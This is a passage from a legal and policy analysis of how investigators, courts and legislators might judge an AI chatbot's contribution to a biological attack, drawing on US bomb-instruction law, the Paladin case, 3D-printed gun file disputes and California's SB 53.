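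The man was also unusually easy to identify as a threat. Álvaro Machado Dias, a professor at the Federal University of São Paulo, pointed out in ABC Color's *Cómo ChatGPT detectó el plan de un padre para matar* (2026) that the case had an identified victim, a method, the means and an imminent date. Someone growing a pathogen under the cover of ordinary research might mention none of these.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

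Investigators also need to know what information the suspect had before he asked the chatbot. Search companies and his own devices may have records of what he looked up. If he opened the relevant paper three weeks before he asked, the developer can show that he already had the information, although not that he understood it. If he searched for days and opened dozens of pages first, a critic can argue that he couldn't find the answer by searching. An empty search history proves little, because he might have used a library or somebody else's computer.

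Purchase records can link a chatbot's advice to what an attacker did. Suppose he orders one piece of equipment, tells the chatbot that his work keeps failing, and an hour later orders the piece it recommended instead. The shop's records and the chat log together would make it hard to argue that he ignored the answer. Investigators would still have to find out whether the new equipment fixed the problem.

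Former teachers and colleagues can describe the suspect's skills, and his notebooks and discarded samples may show what he had tried. This evidence establishes his starting skill, but not how fast he would have improved without a chatbot. In the largest laboratory trial, more than half of the volunteers without chatbots learned to grow cells within eight weeks, so a suspect who could not do it in January might have learned by March without one.

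Laboratory analysis of the agent may reveal less than the public expects. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a US National Academies review concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. Tracing a culture to one chatbot answer would be even harder, because advice leaves no physical trace in the organism.

Investigators could also replay the suspect's requests on the model he used. One replay would prove very little, because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same request differently. If the model gave useful help in 80 runs out of 100, the suspect's experience was typical, but if it did so in only two, he was lucky or very persistent. Replays are most valuable when the original answers are missing, as they were from the Brazilian file, though they show only what the model probably told him.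 They also become less reliable later in the conversation, because each missing answer affected what he asked next.

A faithful replay on a hosted model requires the developer to supply the same version with the safeguards it had at the time, but the developer may have retired that version. The type of account can matter too. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that its moderation policies differ between accounts and that the paid American accounts in the test had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Investigators would therefore want a court order within days of an attack requiring the company to preserve the old system. A replay on the newest model, like the one OpenAI ran for GAO, would reflect any improvements made since the attack.

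Even a perfect replay doesn't provide the comparison that Anthropic asked for. To approximate it, investigators could give experts the suspect's task and a search engine with no AI features. If the experts could not find the information in a week, the developer would struggle to argue that it was readily available. If they found it in ten minutes, that would be weaker evidence of what the suspect could have found, because the suspect may not have known what to search for.

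People with the suspect's education would be a better comparison, provided nobody had told them the answer. Responsible investigators would give them a harmless substitute for the dangerous work, like the tasks in the laboratory trial, and the two sides would argue about whether it was equally difficult. The group would probably also be small. If ten people tried and all failed, the true success rate with search alone could still be as high as about 26%.

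### One invented case, read two ways

Imagine that the police arrest a man before he can release anything. His project had four steps, and he could not start one until he had finished the step before it. He asked a chatbot about each. From his chat logs, searches, purchases and notebooks, investigators put together this table:

| Step | Was the information public? | Had he found it before asking? | Had he failed at the step before asking? | Did he succeed after asking? |
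|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No, he had not tried | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, three times | Yes, at the next attempt |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes, twice | No |

The developer's expert would start with the column on public information, which has four "yes" entries. The man had found half of that information without help. He had never failed at the first two steps, so there is no sign that he needed a chatbot for them. At the fourth step, the chatbot's answer did not work. The expert would conclude that the model gave him nothing new.

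The prosecutor's expert would call the chatbot's help decisive because of the third step. The man failed three times with the published instructions in front of him, then asked the chatbot and succeeded at the next attempt. The public information had not been enough. He could not begin the fourth step without finishing the third, so he might never have got that far alone.

Both experts have read the table correctly, but the developer's expert is describing the information, while the prosecutor's is focusing on what one man managed to do with it. The prosecutor has the better evidence about whether the model made a difference, but "decisive" is too strong, because people who fail three times sometimes succeed on the fourth attempt without help.

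The probability of causation depends on how often people in his position succeed without the chatbot. If its advice was certain to work and a quarter of them would have succeeded at the next attempt anyway, the probability for that attempt is 75%; if three quarters would have, it is 25%. The formula covers only his next attempt. A man who would have succeeded on the tenth try without the chatbot did not need it to finish the step, though it saved him six attempts.

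The details of the fourth attempt could strengthen either side's case. If the chatbot named a specific mistake, and his notebook shows that he corrected that mistake and changed nothing else, the prosecutor's explanation is hard to dispute. If he also bought better equipment and watched several instructional videos that week, nobody could be confident whether the chatbot's advice, the equipment or the videos had helped.

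The second step is more uncertain than either expert would admit. He had not looked for the information, so his not finding it doesn't show how hard it was to find. A test using only search would be most useful here.

His failure at the fourth step matters more for some purposes than for others. In a lawsuit over injuries, the developer could point out that nobody was injured. His getting through a step that had stopped him three times would still matter to a legislator who wanted to know how dangerous the model was.

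The model could have been important even though it made no clear difference at three of the four steps. When each step depends on the one before, help at a single step can be enough to keep the whole project going. Similarly, the significance of OpenAI's three failures in 325 responses depends on whether those three contained the part that the user could not supply himself.

### When the model runs on the suspect's own computer

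Much of this evidence would not exist if the man used an open-weight model on his own machine. The developer would have no account in his name, no conversations on its servers and no monitoring that could have flagged him, so it could not have warned the FBI as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case.

The only record of the conversation may be on the suspect's computer, and he can delete it, encrypt it, or never save it at all. Investigators might find only the model's files, which would prove that he had the model but not that he used it.

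Investigators could still use his searches, purchases and notebooks to answer the first two questions in the table, and perhaps to date his failures and successes. But without a record of when he asked the model, they could not say whether a success came before or after its advice. At the third step, they would see three failures and then a success, but could not tell whether he succeeded because of a chatbot, a video or practice.

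Replaying requests would be easier in one respect with a downloaded model, because it does not change when its developer releases a new one. Investigators who found the attacker's copy could run the exact version he used without anyone's permission, but they would first need to know what he had asked. If he had retrained the model to remove its refusals, the developer could also argue that this was no longer the model it had released.

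With so little evidence, a developer could claim that its model had added nothing, a critic could claim that it had made the attack possible, and neither could prove the other wrong. In court, the lack of evidence would usually help the developer, because the prosecutor or the injured person has to prove the case. A company that hosts its model, keeps complete logs and reports dangerous users would create evidence that others could use against it, while a company that published its model's weights would have no logs to hand over. If lawmakers made companies liable only when someone could prove what the model had contributed, most of the liability would fall on the companies that kept the best records.

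## Bomb-making instructions after the Oklahoma City bombing

Congress has already had one long argument about dangerous instructions that anyone could find. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh set off a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein of California wanted to ban the spread of such instructions, and her opponents answered that the instructions were in every library. In 1999 Congress passed a law that covers biological weapons as well as bombs and applies whether or not the instructions were already public.

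### Feinstein's ban

At a Senate subcommittee hearing three weeks after the bombing, civil-liberties experts said that the First Amendment protected most of this material and that controlling what people posted on computer networks was nearly impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*. A former federal prosecutor pointed out that the latest Encyclopaedia Britannica had information on making the same kind of explosive.

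Feinstein's first draft would have punished anyone who had reason to know that the information they distributed could be used to make a bomb. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995) reports that Don Haines, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, said newspapers would have been liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb. A chemistry textbook publisher would have had the same worry. Feinstein narrowed the text, and in June 1995 the Senate unanimously approved a version that applied only to people who intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime.

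House and Senate negotiators removed the ban from the final anti-terrorism law and ordered the attorney general to study the subject instead. In April 1996 Senator Joe Biden tried to restore it and lost 51 to 48. The Senate approved the ban again that June in a defense bill, but negotiators removed it again.

Both sides cited how easy the instructions were to find. Opponents thought this made a ban useless, while Feinstein thought it made one urgent. In a 1997 debate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), she complained that "this material is now so easy to get". An AI developer could face the same disagreement after an attack. If its witnesses show a committee how quickly a search engine finds everything in the chat logs, some senators will conclude that the chatbot is harmless, and others will want to restrict the search engine too.

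### What the Justice Department found

The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) agreed with Feinstein's opponents that bomb-making information was easy to get. Its committee did what it called a cursory search of the Library of Congress and found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and similar weapons. The FBI's explosives unit had about 48 underground titles, all easy to buy, and a committee member found more than 110 texts through a single website. Some useful sources were respectable publications, including a 1918 pamphlet on clearing rocks from farmland. A bombing suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted building his devices from an article in Reader's Digest.

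The committee used a version of the already-online defense for its own report. Its members discussed whether printing titles and excerpts would help bombers, and decided that the information was so easy to get that publishing it would create "no additional risk". They were probably right, because anyone who could use their list could also use a library catalogue, and readers couldn't ask the list follow-up questions as they can with an AI model.

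The department also concluded that criminals used this literature, although most of its evidence was indirect. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet. Investigators also found manuals in the home of a man who had murdered a federal judge with a bomb, and among people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center attack. The department considered owning a manual strong circumstantial evidence of using it, although ownership does not prove that someone followed the instructions.

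The department had much less evidence on whether the manuals made a difference, and nobody had run a trial to measure how much they helped people build bombs. An FBI survey showed bombings rising almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department acknowledged that it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, came from published instructions.

Two of the department's cases involved ricin. Members of the Patriots Council, a Minnesota tax-protest group, learned to make it from a mail-order pamphlet and considered using it on federal agents or local sheriffs. They had 0.7 grams, which the department put at more than 100 lethal doses, and the FBI arrested them before they used it. In 1993 Thomas Lavy tried to cross the Canadian border with 130 grams of ricin. A search of his cabin turned up mail-order books that explained how to make it, and he killed himself before his trial.

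A developer could cite the Minnesota group to show that people were making a toxin from public instructions long before chatbots, so the chance of success without a model was never zero. A critic could answer that ricin doesn't spread from person to person, and that making it is poor evidence of what the same people could have done with a virus. By contrast, the department knew of no working nuclear device built from published information, although it knew of about 117 nuclear threats since 1970, roughly half of them accompanied by material from public sources.

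Some online help was already interactive. In August 1996 one member of an internet discussion group asked for an explosive recipe and got a reply the next day. Another complained that he had nearly blown his arms off with a recipe from the group, and was told that it was his own fault and he should stop snivelling. He might have learned from a chatbot what he had done wrong, but he could not have learned it from any of the 110 texts.

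### What the Constitution would allow

Availability mattered most in the department's legal analysis, where it weighed heavily against banning the instructions themselves. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a case about a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name, the Supreme Court had held that the government can rarely punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully. Once information is public, punishing one more publisher does too little good to justify the restriction. Congress was not going to ban encyclopedias and army manuals, so the department saw no way to ban underground manuals containing the same facts.

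*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) also protected advocacy. Under that ruling, the government can punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speech is intended to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to do so. A manual that a reader might act on a year later would almost never meet that test.

But the department thought a speaker could be criminally liable for knowingly helping a particular criminal, even with public information. It gave the example of an architecture professor who hands out the plans of a bank. He can give them to his students, but if he gives them to robbers in order to help them, and they rob the bank, he is an accomplice, even if he copied the plans from a textbook or got them at city hall.

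Existing federal law left a gap. A person was an accomplice only if he wanted the crime to succeed and someone committed it, and a conspirator only if he agreed to it. Suppose a customer tells a bookseller that he needs a manual to blow up a courthouse, and the bookseller sells him one without caring whether he does it. The bookseller hasn't agreed to the bombing and doesn't want it to succeed. If the police catch the customer before he builds anything, there may also be no crime for the bookseller to have assisted.

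Biden wanted a law for cases like this one, and the department supported him, though it called the constitutional question "far from certain". It took seriously an objection from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who feared that people would stop sharing information whenever they saw a modest chance of criminal use, because they could not trust juries to judge that chance fairly. The department answered that such a law would require the bookseller to turn away only one customer. If it instead punished him for what some unknown reader might do, he would have to stop selling the book to be safe.

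### The law of 1999

In June 1997 the Senate voted 94 to 0 for a version based on the department's advice, but negotiators removed that one as well. In April 1999, two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Littleton, Colorado. A month later the Senate passed another version, from Feinstein and the Republican Orrin Hatch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net*. The ban became law that summer as part of a bill that both houses passed with little comment, for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation.

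The result is section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. It applies to anyone who teaches, demonstrates or distributes information about making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. A prosecutor can then prove guilt in either of two ways:

- **Purpose.** The defendant intended that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. He need not have had any particular reader in mind.
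- **Knowledge.** The defendant gave the information to someone, knowing that this person intended to use it for a federal crime of violence. He need not have wanted the crime to happen.

Four hypothetical people show how the two routes differ. Each distributes the same page of bomb-making instructions, which is also in the public library.

| Who distributes the page | Guilty by purpose? | Guilty by knowledge? |
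|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia publisher who realises that some reader may misuse it | No | No |
| An activist who posts it in the hope that strangers will bomb something | Yes | No |
| A bookseller who sells it to a customer who has announced a plan | No | Yes |
| A man who gives it to a friend for an attack they both want | Yes | Yes |

The page is the same in every row, so the outcome depends entirely on what the person distributing it wanted or knew. Feinstein's first draft could have applied to all four cases.

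The law uses another statute's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which the Congressional Research Service confirms includes "any weapon involving a biological agent, toxin, or vector". The maximum sentence is 20 years. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* reproduces a recent copy of the code, in which the section was still in force.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the information was secret or hard to find, that the recipient needed it, or that he went on to attack anyone. A defendant could be guilty even if every library in the country had the same instructions, and a jury would not have to estimate how much his page added to what the recipient could already do. Availability can still help a defendant indirectly, because someone who reprints a manual that every bookshop sells probably has an innocent reason. Feinstein argued conversely that a manual with no lawful use was itself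 a sign of criminal purpose, and the Justice Department accepted that such a manual would be evidence of intent.

The prosecutor must connect the information to a federal crime of violence. That term had two definitions in 2003, but the Supreme Court struck down the broader one as too vague in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The remaining definition requires the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force. The Court treated poisoning as force in *United States v. Castleman* (2014), so releasing a pathogen to kill people should qualify, though making one and storing it might not.

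The law did little to make the instructions harder to find. The San Jose Mercury News opinion article *Hit-and-miss Crackdown On Weapons Books* (May 2000) complained that online booksellers still offered dozens of weapons manuals and could probably deliver them within a day. The complaint was accurate, but Congress had given up on removing the manuals when it accepted the department's advice.

### A murder manual in Maryland and a seller in Portsmouth

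While Congress was debating the ban, a civil case tested whether a publisher that admitted to a bad purpose could be held liable. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a book that explained how to commit murder for hire. James Perry bought it by mail order, followed several of its instructions, and killed three people in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* for aiding and abetting the murders.

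Paladin asked the court to end the case before trial. For that motion only, it stipulated that it had intended and known that criminals would use the book to plan murders, but had known nothing about Perry's plans. It argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The district court agreed in 1996, finding the book repugnant but not a call to action.

The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in November 1997. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judges focused on the publisher's admission that it knew killers would use the book. They described *Hit Man* as so narrowly focused that it was "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals", in a passage that Frissell copied to a mailing list (*RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES*, 1997). Their decision did not depend on whether Perry could have learned the same techniques elsewhere. The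 U.S. Department of Justice had argued seven months earlier that a publisher's intent could remove its protection.

The ruling gives only limited support for suing an AI company. The appeals court decided only that the families could go to trial, and Paladin settled in 1999 before a jury heard the case. An AI developer is also unlikely to make the stipulation that Paladin made. Without that stipulation, the families would have had to prove what Paladin wanted, and Paladin could have pointed to its other customers, such as crime novelists and the police.

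English courts have been harder on sellers. Terence Brown, a Portsmouth man, collected weapons manuals from the internet and sold them on discs to make money. He argued that he was exercising his freedom of expression, but in *R v Brown* (2011) the Court of Appeal upheld his convictions, even though his customers could have found the manuals online themselves. One of the offences, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, is collecting, without a reasonable excuse, information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Prosecutors do not have to show that the collector wanted to help anyone commit an attack.

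Availability failed as a defense in both countries, for different reasons. In the American case, the publisher's admitted purpose outweighed it. The English offence depends mainly on what the information is useful for. This is close to the rule Feinstein first proposed, which the Justice Department thought the First Amendment would not allow.

### How prosecutors have used the law

In 2003 Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California whose website carried bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty under section 842(p) and received a year in prison. Prosecutors did not charge David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who put a copy of the same instructions on his own site to make a point about free speech.

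The two men's purposes may explain the difference, as the law intends. A less flattering explanation is that prosecutors trust professors more than anarchists. Similarly, according to the New York Public Library catalogue's description of a history of weapons manuals, the fight over policing them has long depended on whether the people spreading them are legitimate. A large AI company would have the professor's advantage because it has an obvious lawful business, and a prosecutor who accused it of wanting a biological attack would sound absurd.

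Proving purpose can be difficult even against a less respectable defendant. Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had served time for arson, told an audience in San Diego in 2003 how he had made a firebomb. The jury at his trial could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, was sentenced to 30 months in 2020 for giving explosives instructions to people online, including an undercover FBI agent. His case is closer to a chatbot conversation because he gave the instructions to individuals.

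Convictions appear to be rare. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court records, counts 12 in the 2026 fiscal year under all of section 842, which also covers offences such as dealing in explosives without a licence.

### Whose knowledge counts when a chatbot answers

Section 842(p) applies to "any person", which under federal law includes companies but not software, so the defendant would have to be the developer or someone who works there.

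The purpose route is almost useless against an ordinary developer such as OpenAI, which does not want its customers to release pathogens. The department reads "intent" as requiring a conscious purpose, so proof that the company could foresee misuse, or had even rated its own model High for biological risk, would not be enough. A business that sold a chatbot to extremists as an attack planner would be in Paladin's position and might be guilty.

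Proving knowledge is more promising for a prosecutor because users sometimes say what they are planning. Between two people, a stated plan would normally be enough to prove it. The department wrote that a court should typically find knowledge when the recipient clearly tells the distributor that he wants the information for a crime. The distributor must be aware of a high probability that the recipient intends the crime, but he doesn't have to be certain that it will happen.

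A user may tell a chatbot about a planned attack without any person learning of it. Suppose that on Monday a man tells a chatbot that he plans to poison his colleagues and asks how to make a toxin. The chatbot gives him three answers, and the company's software flags the conversation. On Wednesday an employee reads it and believes him. The company closes his account on Friday, after the chatbot has given him four more answers.

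The last four answers give the prosecutor the strongest case. American courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, so from Wednesday the company knew what the man intended and kept supplying him. It could argue that the reviewer had doubts, which a jury would have to decide, or that the reviewer had no power to close the account, which is a poor excuse. If the company had closed the account on Wednesday, it would have been safe under section 842(p), which doesn't require anyone to call the police.

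The first three answers are much harder to prosecute. No one at the company knew about the plan when the chatbot gave those answers, so a court would have to treat the software's processing of the man's message as the company's knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that a company shouldn't escape the law by replacing the bookseller with a machine. The defense would reply that Congress meant human knowledge when it wrote "knowing", and that courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The defense would probably win. Florida's attorney general faces a similar difficulty in his criminal investigation of OpenAI.

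An unread flag falls between these two cases. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A backlog of unread flags would not meet that test, but an instruction to ignore flags on paying customers' accounts might. The rule gives developers a bad incentive to review fewer conversations, because what employees learn from reviewing them could help convict the developer.

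In 1997 the department considered a different wording that would fit chatbots better. It would have punished anyone who gave a particular person bomb-making information with "reasonable cause to believe" that the person would use it for a crime. A flagged message announcing a poisoning could satisfy that standard even if no employee had opened it. The department preferred actual knowledge, because a publisher who knew his audience included a few suspicious people might otherwise stop publishing for everybody. That worry is much weaker for a chatbot, which can refuse one user without refusing the rest. Legislators drafting criminal rules for AI companies could reasonably revive the rejected wording, although false alarms would then lead chatbots to refuse many innocent users.

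Neither version of the law applies to the company if an attacker says he is a vaccine researcher and the company has no reason to doubt him. An open-weight developer is even less likely to be liable, because it publishes the model to everyone at once and never learns what any user plans. It belongs in the same row of the table as the encyclopedia publisher and most people who post files for printing guns.

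American law may also return to judging the content of publications when the subject is biology. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) that a speaker's intent is usually a poor basis for restricting published information, because a recipe is equally dangerous whatever its publisher intended. He would generally protect such publications but allowed for an exception where the harm could be extraordinarily severe, as with instructions for biological weapons. Availability would matter again in that narrow category, because a ban can help only while the information is still hard to find.

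## Printable gun files and the argument that they were already posted

Section 842(p) depends on what a distributor wants or knows, so it treats a recipe the same whether it is in a library or on a website. A later dispute over computer files for making guns depended on where the information was and how ready it was to use. One side argued in court that the files were already on the internet, and a judge explained why he thought posting them again could still do harm.

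### The warning of 2013 and the settlement of 2018

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. Its designs include the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company posted files for several weapons at the end of 2012. In 2013, the State Department warned the company that it might have broken the law, according to ABA Journal's *Judge blocks publication of blueprints for 3D-printed guns in multistate suit*. Foreigners can download anything on a public website, so the department considered posting the files a form of arms export. It advised the company to take them down and to ask for an official ruling if it thought the export rules did not apply.

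The rulings were slow to come, and in 2015 Defense Distributed sued in Texas, arguing that the department was censoring it. The department told the court that anyone with a printer could use the files to make a lethal gun "automatically" and could easily adapt it to get past metal detectors. A trial judge and then an appeals court refused to block the department.

In April 2018 the department settled a case it had been winning and agreed to let the company publish. It issued the permission on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and eleven more states soon joined them. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the release with a temporary order the day before the files were due online. On 27 August he replaced the order with an injunction, *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2018), in which he noted that the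 settlement did not explain the department's "dramatic change of position".

Lasnik thought the states would probably win because the department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires before an item is removed from the list of controlled arms. To get an injunction, the states also had to show that they would probably suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. On this point, the company argued that the files were already available online.

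### "Already on the internet"

In Lasnik's summary, Defense Distributed and its allies argued that the department's decision could not cause the states' injuries because nine "of the CAD [computer-aided design] files at issue are already on the internet". The company had itself reposted those nine on 27 July and removed them when Lasnik issued his temporary order.

This goes further than OpenAI's statement after the Florida State shooting, because Defense Distributed also argued that one more copy would make no difference.

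Lasnik gave four reasons for rejecting the argument. First, he doubted that the nine files were available in any useful sense. He wrote that a skilled user might find one in the "dark or remote recesses of the internet", but that this did not make it harmless to post the same file on Defense Distributed's site.

Some invented figures show why this is a good point. Suppose 10,000 people would like to print an untraceable gun. A hundred of them are able and willing to hunt for the file on a file-sharing network, while 2,000 would download it from a well-known website. The file is on the internet in both cases, but 1,900 more people get it when the website posts it. Lasnik's order contains no such figures, so he was relying on common sense about how people behave.

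He also pointed out that nobody had shown when the nine files went up or whether the government had approved their release. Under the export rules, posting a file without approval does not put it in the public domain. Without that rule, a publisher could post a file illegally, wait for others to copy it, and then cite the copies as proof that the restriction was pointless. An AI developer could benefit in the same way without planning to. If users paste a chatbot's answers onto public forums, the developer of the next chatbot can truthfully say that those answers were already online.

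Many of the company's files had not been released, including designs by other people and any it might create later. This limits the availability argument to the nine files already online, but doesn't rebut it for those files. A court could apply the same limit to a chat log. If a developer found published sources for nine of its model's ten answers, it would still not have shown that the tenth was available.

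Lasnik's last reason is the weakest. He inferred from the company's "dogged pursuit of the right to publish these files", and from the alarm in Congress, the White House and the states, that further publication must matter. But people go to court over principles, and politicians can be alarmed by things that turn out to be harmless. The inference may work better for chatbots. Customers pay for them although search engines are free, which suggests that chatbots offer something extra, even if only convenience.

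Even Lasnik's better reasons would not settle who was to blame for a particular attack. He had to predict whether posting the files would probably do harm across 19 states and the District of Columbia, and a small increase in the number of people with untraceable guns would be enough to count as harm. After a biological attack, a developer could agree with everything he wrote about remote corners of the internet and still argue that this attacker, with a biology degree and a year to spare, would have found the papers himself.

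### How ready-to-use files stayed under control

In January 2020 the government moved most non-military guns, along with their files, from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. That should have freed the files from export control, because Commerce normally does not control published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is exempt once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it along, and posting it on a public website is enough. The general rule therefore works much like the already-online defense, except that the publisher can make the information public himself.

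The Commerce Department first planned to apply this rule to gun files too. Many public commenters objected, while a few supported the plan. One supporter wrote that so many books, videos and forums already explained firearms that it was hard to imagine any information about making them that was not public. In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020), the department agreed that such information is "often widely available" but still made gun files an exception to the rule.

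The exception, 734.7(c), has three parts. The file must be for producing a firearm or its frame or receiver, which is the gun's main body. Someone must have made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format. And it must be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled cutting machine or similar equipment that will use it to make the gun or part. The same design can therefore be free or controlled:

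| Form of the design | Does the exception cover it? |
|---|---|
| Printed in a library book | No |
| Machine-ready file on a public website | Yes |
| Design file on a public website that needs converting first | No, according to the states |
| Machine-ready file mailed from one American to another within the country | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a machine-ready file is functional because it can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun. A book only informs its reader, who must still make the gun. The bureau also had legal reasons to keep the exception narrow, since it regulates exports and wanted to respect the First Amendment.

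The distinction between covered and uncovered files is easy to get around. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, repeats the states' complaint in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* that common software can convert an uncovered design file into a covered one. If the conversion takes a few clicks, a publisher can post the uncovered file and leave the conversion to the user. A rule against chatbots producing complete laboratory instructions would have the same weakness if a chatbot could still answer, one at a time, every question the instructions would have covered.

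Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia challenged the transfer, and in March 2020 another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, blocked it for the gun files. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out his order in April 2021 by two votes to one. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson and Whaley, 2021), the majority held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing these decisions, and said Lasnik had been wrong to suggest otherwise in 2018. It did not discuss whether the files were already available or whether posting them would do harm, so Lasnik's four reasons are a trial judge's preliminary view that the Ninth Circuit neither approved nor rejected in that case.

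Commerce's control over the files took effect on 26 May 2021, according to a Federal Register notice (2021). The exception was still in the regulations in mid-August 2026.

### The files kept circulating

People who call such rules futile have a good deal of evidence. Lasnik's injunction kept the files off public websites but let the company email or mail them within the United States. He cited this to show that the burden on free speech was light, but it also meant that a determined American could still get the files. From August to November 2018, Defense Distributed mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards (Krause, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The company resumed publishing online in 2020. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, DEFCAD, a website for gun designs, opened its files to the public (AmmoLand, *DEFCAD Makes 3D Gun Files Public as 9th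 Circuit Kills Injunction*, 2021).

But because of the rules, Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its site, sends files over encrypted connections, and excludes people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms license. Some of the people it turns away will get the files elsewhere, and others will give up. The court rulings include no figures for either group, so readers cannot tell from them whether the restrictions kept many guns from being made or almost none.

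One of those exclusions exists because of New Jersey, which in November 2018 made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. The offense covers distribution "by any means", which includes mailing a drive, and the wording makes no exception for files that are already online.

Defense Distributed argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, but in February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it gave too little detail in its complaint about how people used its code. The libertarian Cato Institute, which supported the company, had argued during the 2018 dispute, in *Yes, Washington, First Amendment Even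 Protects Firearm Blueprints*, that blueprints are protected speech.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. The justices had not yet agreed to when Josh C reported the request in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. A separate ruling that month favored the company, but it concerned physical kits and parts and did not change the rules on files (The Daily Record, *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules*, 2026).

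California, Colorado, New York and Washington are moving to restrict 3D printers themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. Legislators who concluded after a biological attack that the information could not be contained might similarly regulate the companies that sell laboratory materials and equipment. An AI developer would probably welcome that, and it could be good policy whether or not the chatbot had made a difference to the attack.

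### From a printable file to a chatbot's answer

The gun-file dispute helps critics of AI developers because the Commerce Department accepted that the information was widely available but still restricted it in the form that required the least work from the user. If a chatbot turns scattered papers into a plan that a beginner can follow, the fact that the papers were public doesn't address how much work the chatbot saved. California's frontier AI law raises a related problem because it includes a test of whether information is public elsewhere in "substantially similar form".

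The comparison with printable gun files is imperfect, mostly in ways that help the developer. A printable file is complete, and a printer can follow it even if the user understands nothing. Written laboratory advice has to be carried out by a person, who may misread it or lack the skill. Few volunteers in the largest laboratory trial finished the core tasks, even with chatbots. By the Commerce Department's reasoning, most of what a chatbot writes would be treated like a library book.

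The free-speech argument is also easier to make for a chatbot's answer than for a machine-ready gun file, because a person reads the answer. An open-weight developer might have more trouble defending the model itself under the Third Circuit's test, because the model is a file of numbers that mainly makes a computer do something. The developer could still point to researchers who study and discuss those numbers as evidence of expressive use.

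A gun file is also fixed, which makes it much easier to regulate. An official can print it and see what comes out before anyone has committed a crime. After a shooting, investigators who recover the killer's copy can compare it with the one on the company's website. A chatbot generates each answer on request, and the next person may get a different one, so a regulator can only estimate how often a model gives dangerous help.

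That variability can make a chatbot more useful than a file. Lasnik noted that printed guns were unstable and inaccurate. Someone whose print fails learns nothing new by reopening the file, but he can ask a chatbot what went wrong.

The comparison with printable gun files would be much closer if a model wrote instructions that automated laboratory equipment could carry out directly. The user would then need far less skill, and the developer could no longer compare its model's output to a book.

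## The public-availability exclusion in California's frontier AI law

California law includes a version of the already-online defense. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of such models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

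SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that a model gives a user "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The public version must come from "a source other than a foundation model", which rules out ChatGPT, Claude and other general-purpose models.

The public-availability exclusion in California's frontier AI law leaves out risks from information that people can get from other public sources. After a biological attack, a developer could cite the exclusion as a reason for not reporting the attack to the state.

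### From SB 1047 to SB 53

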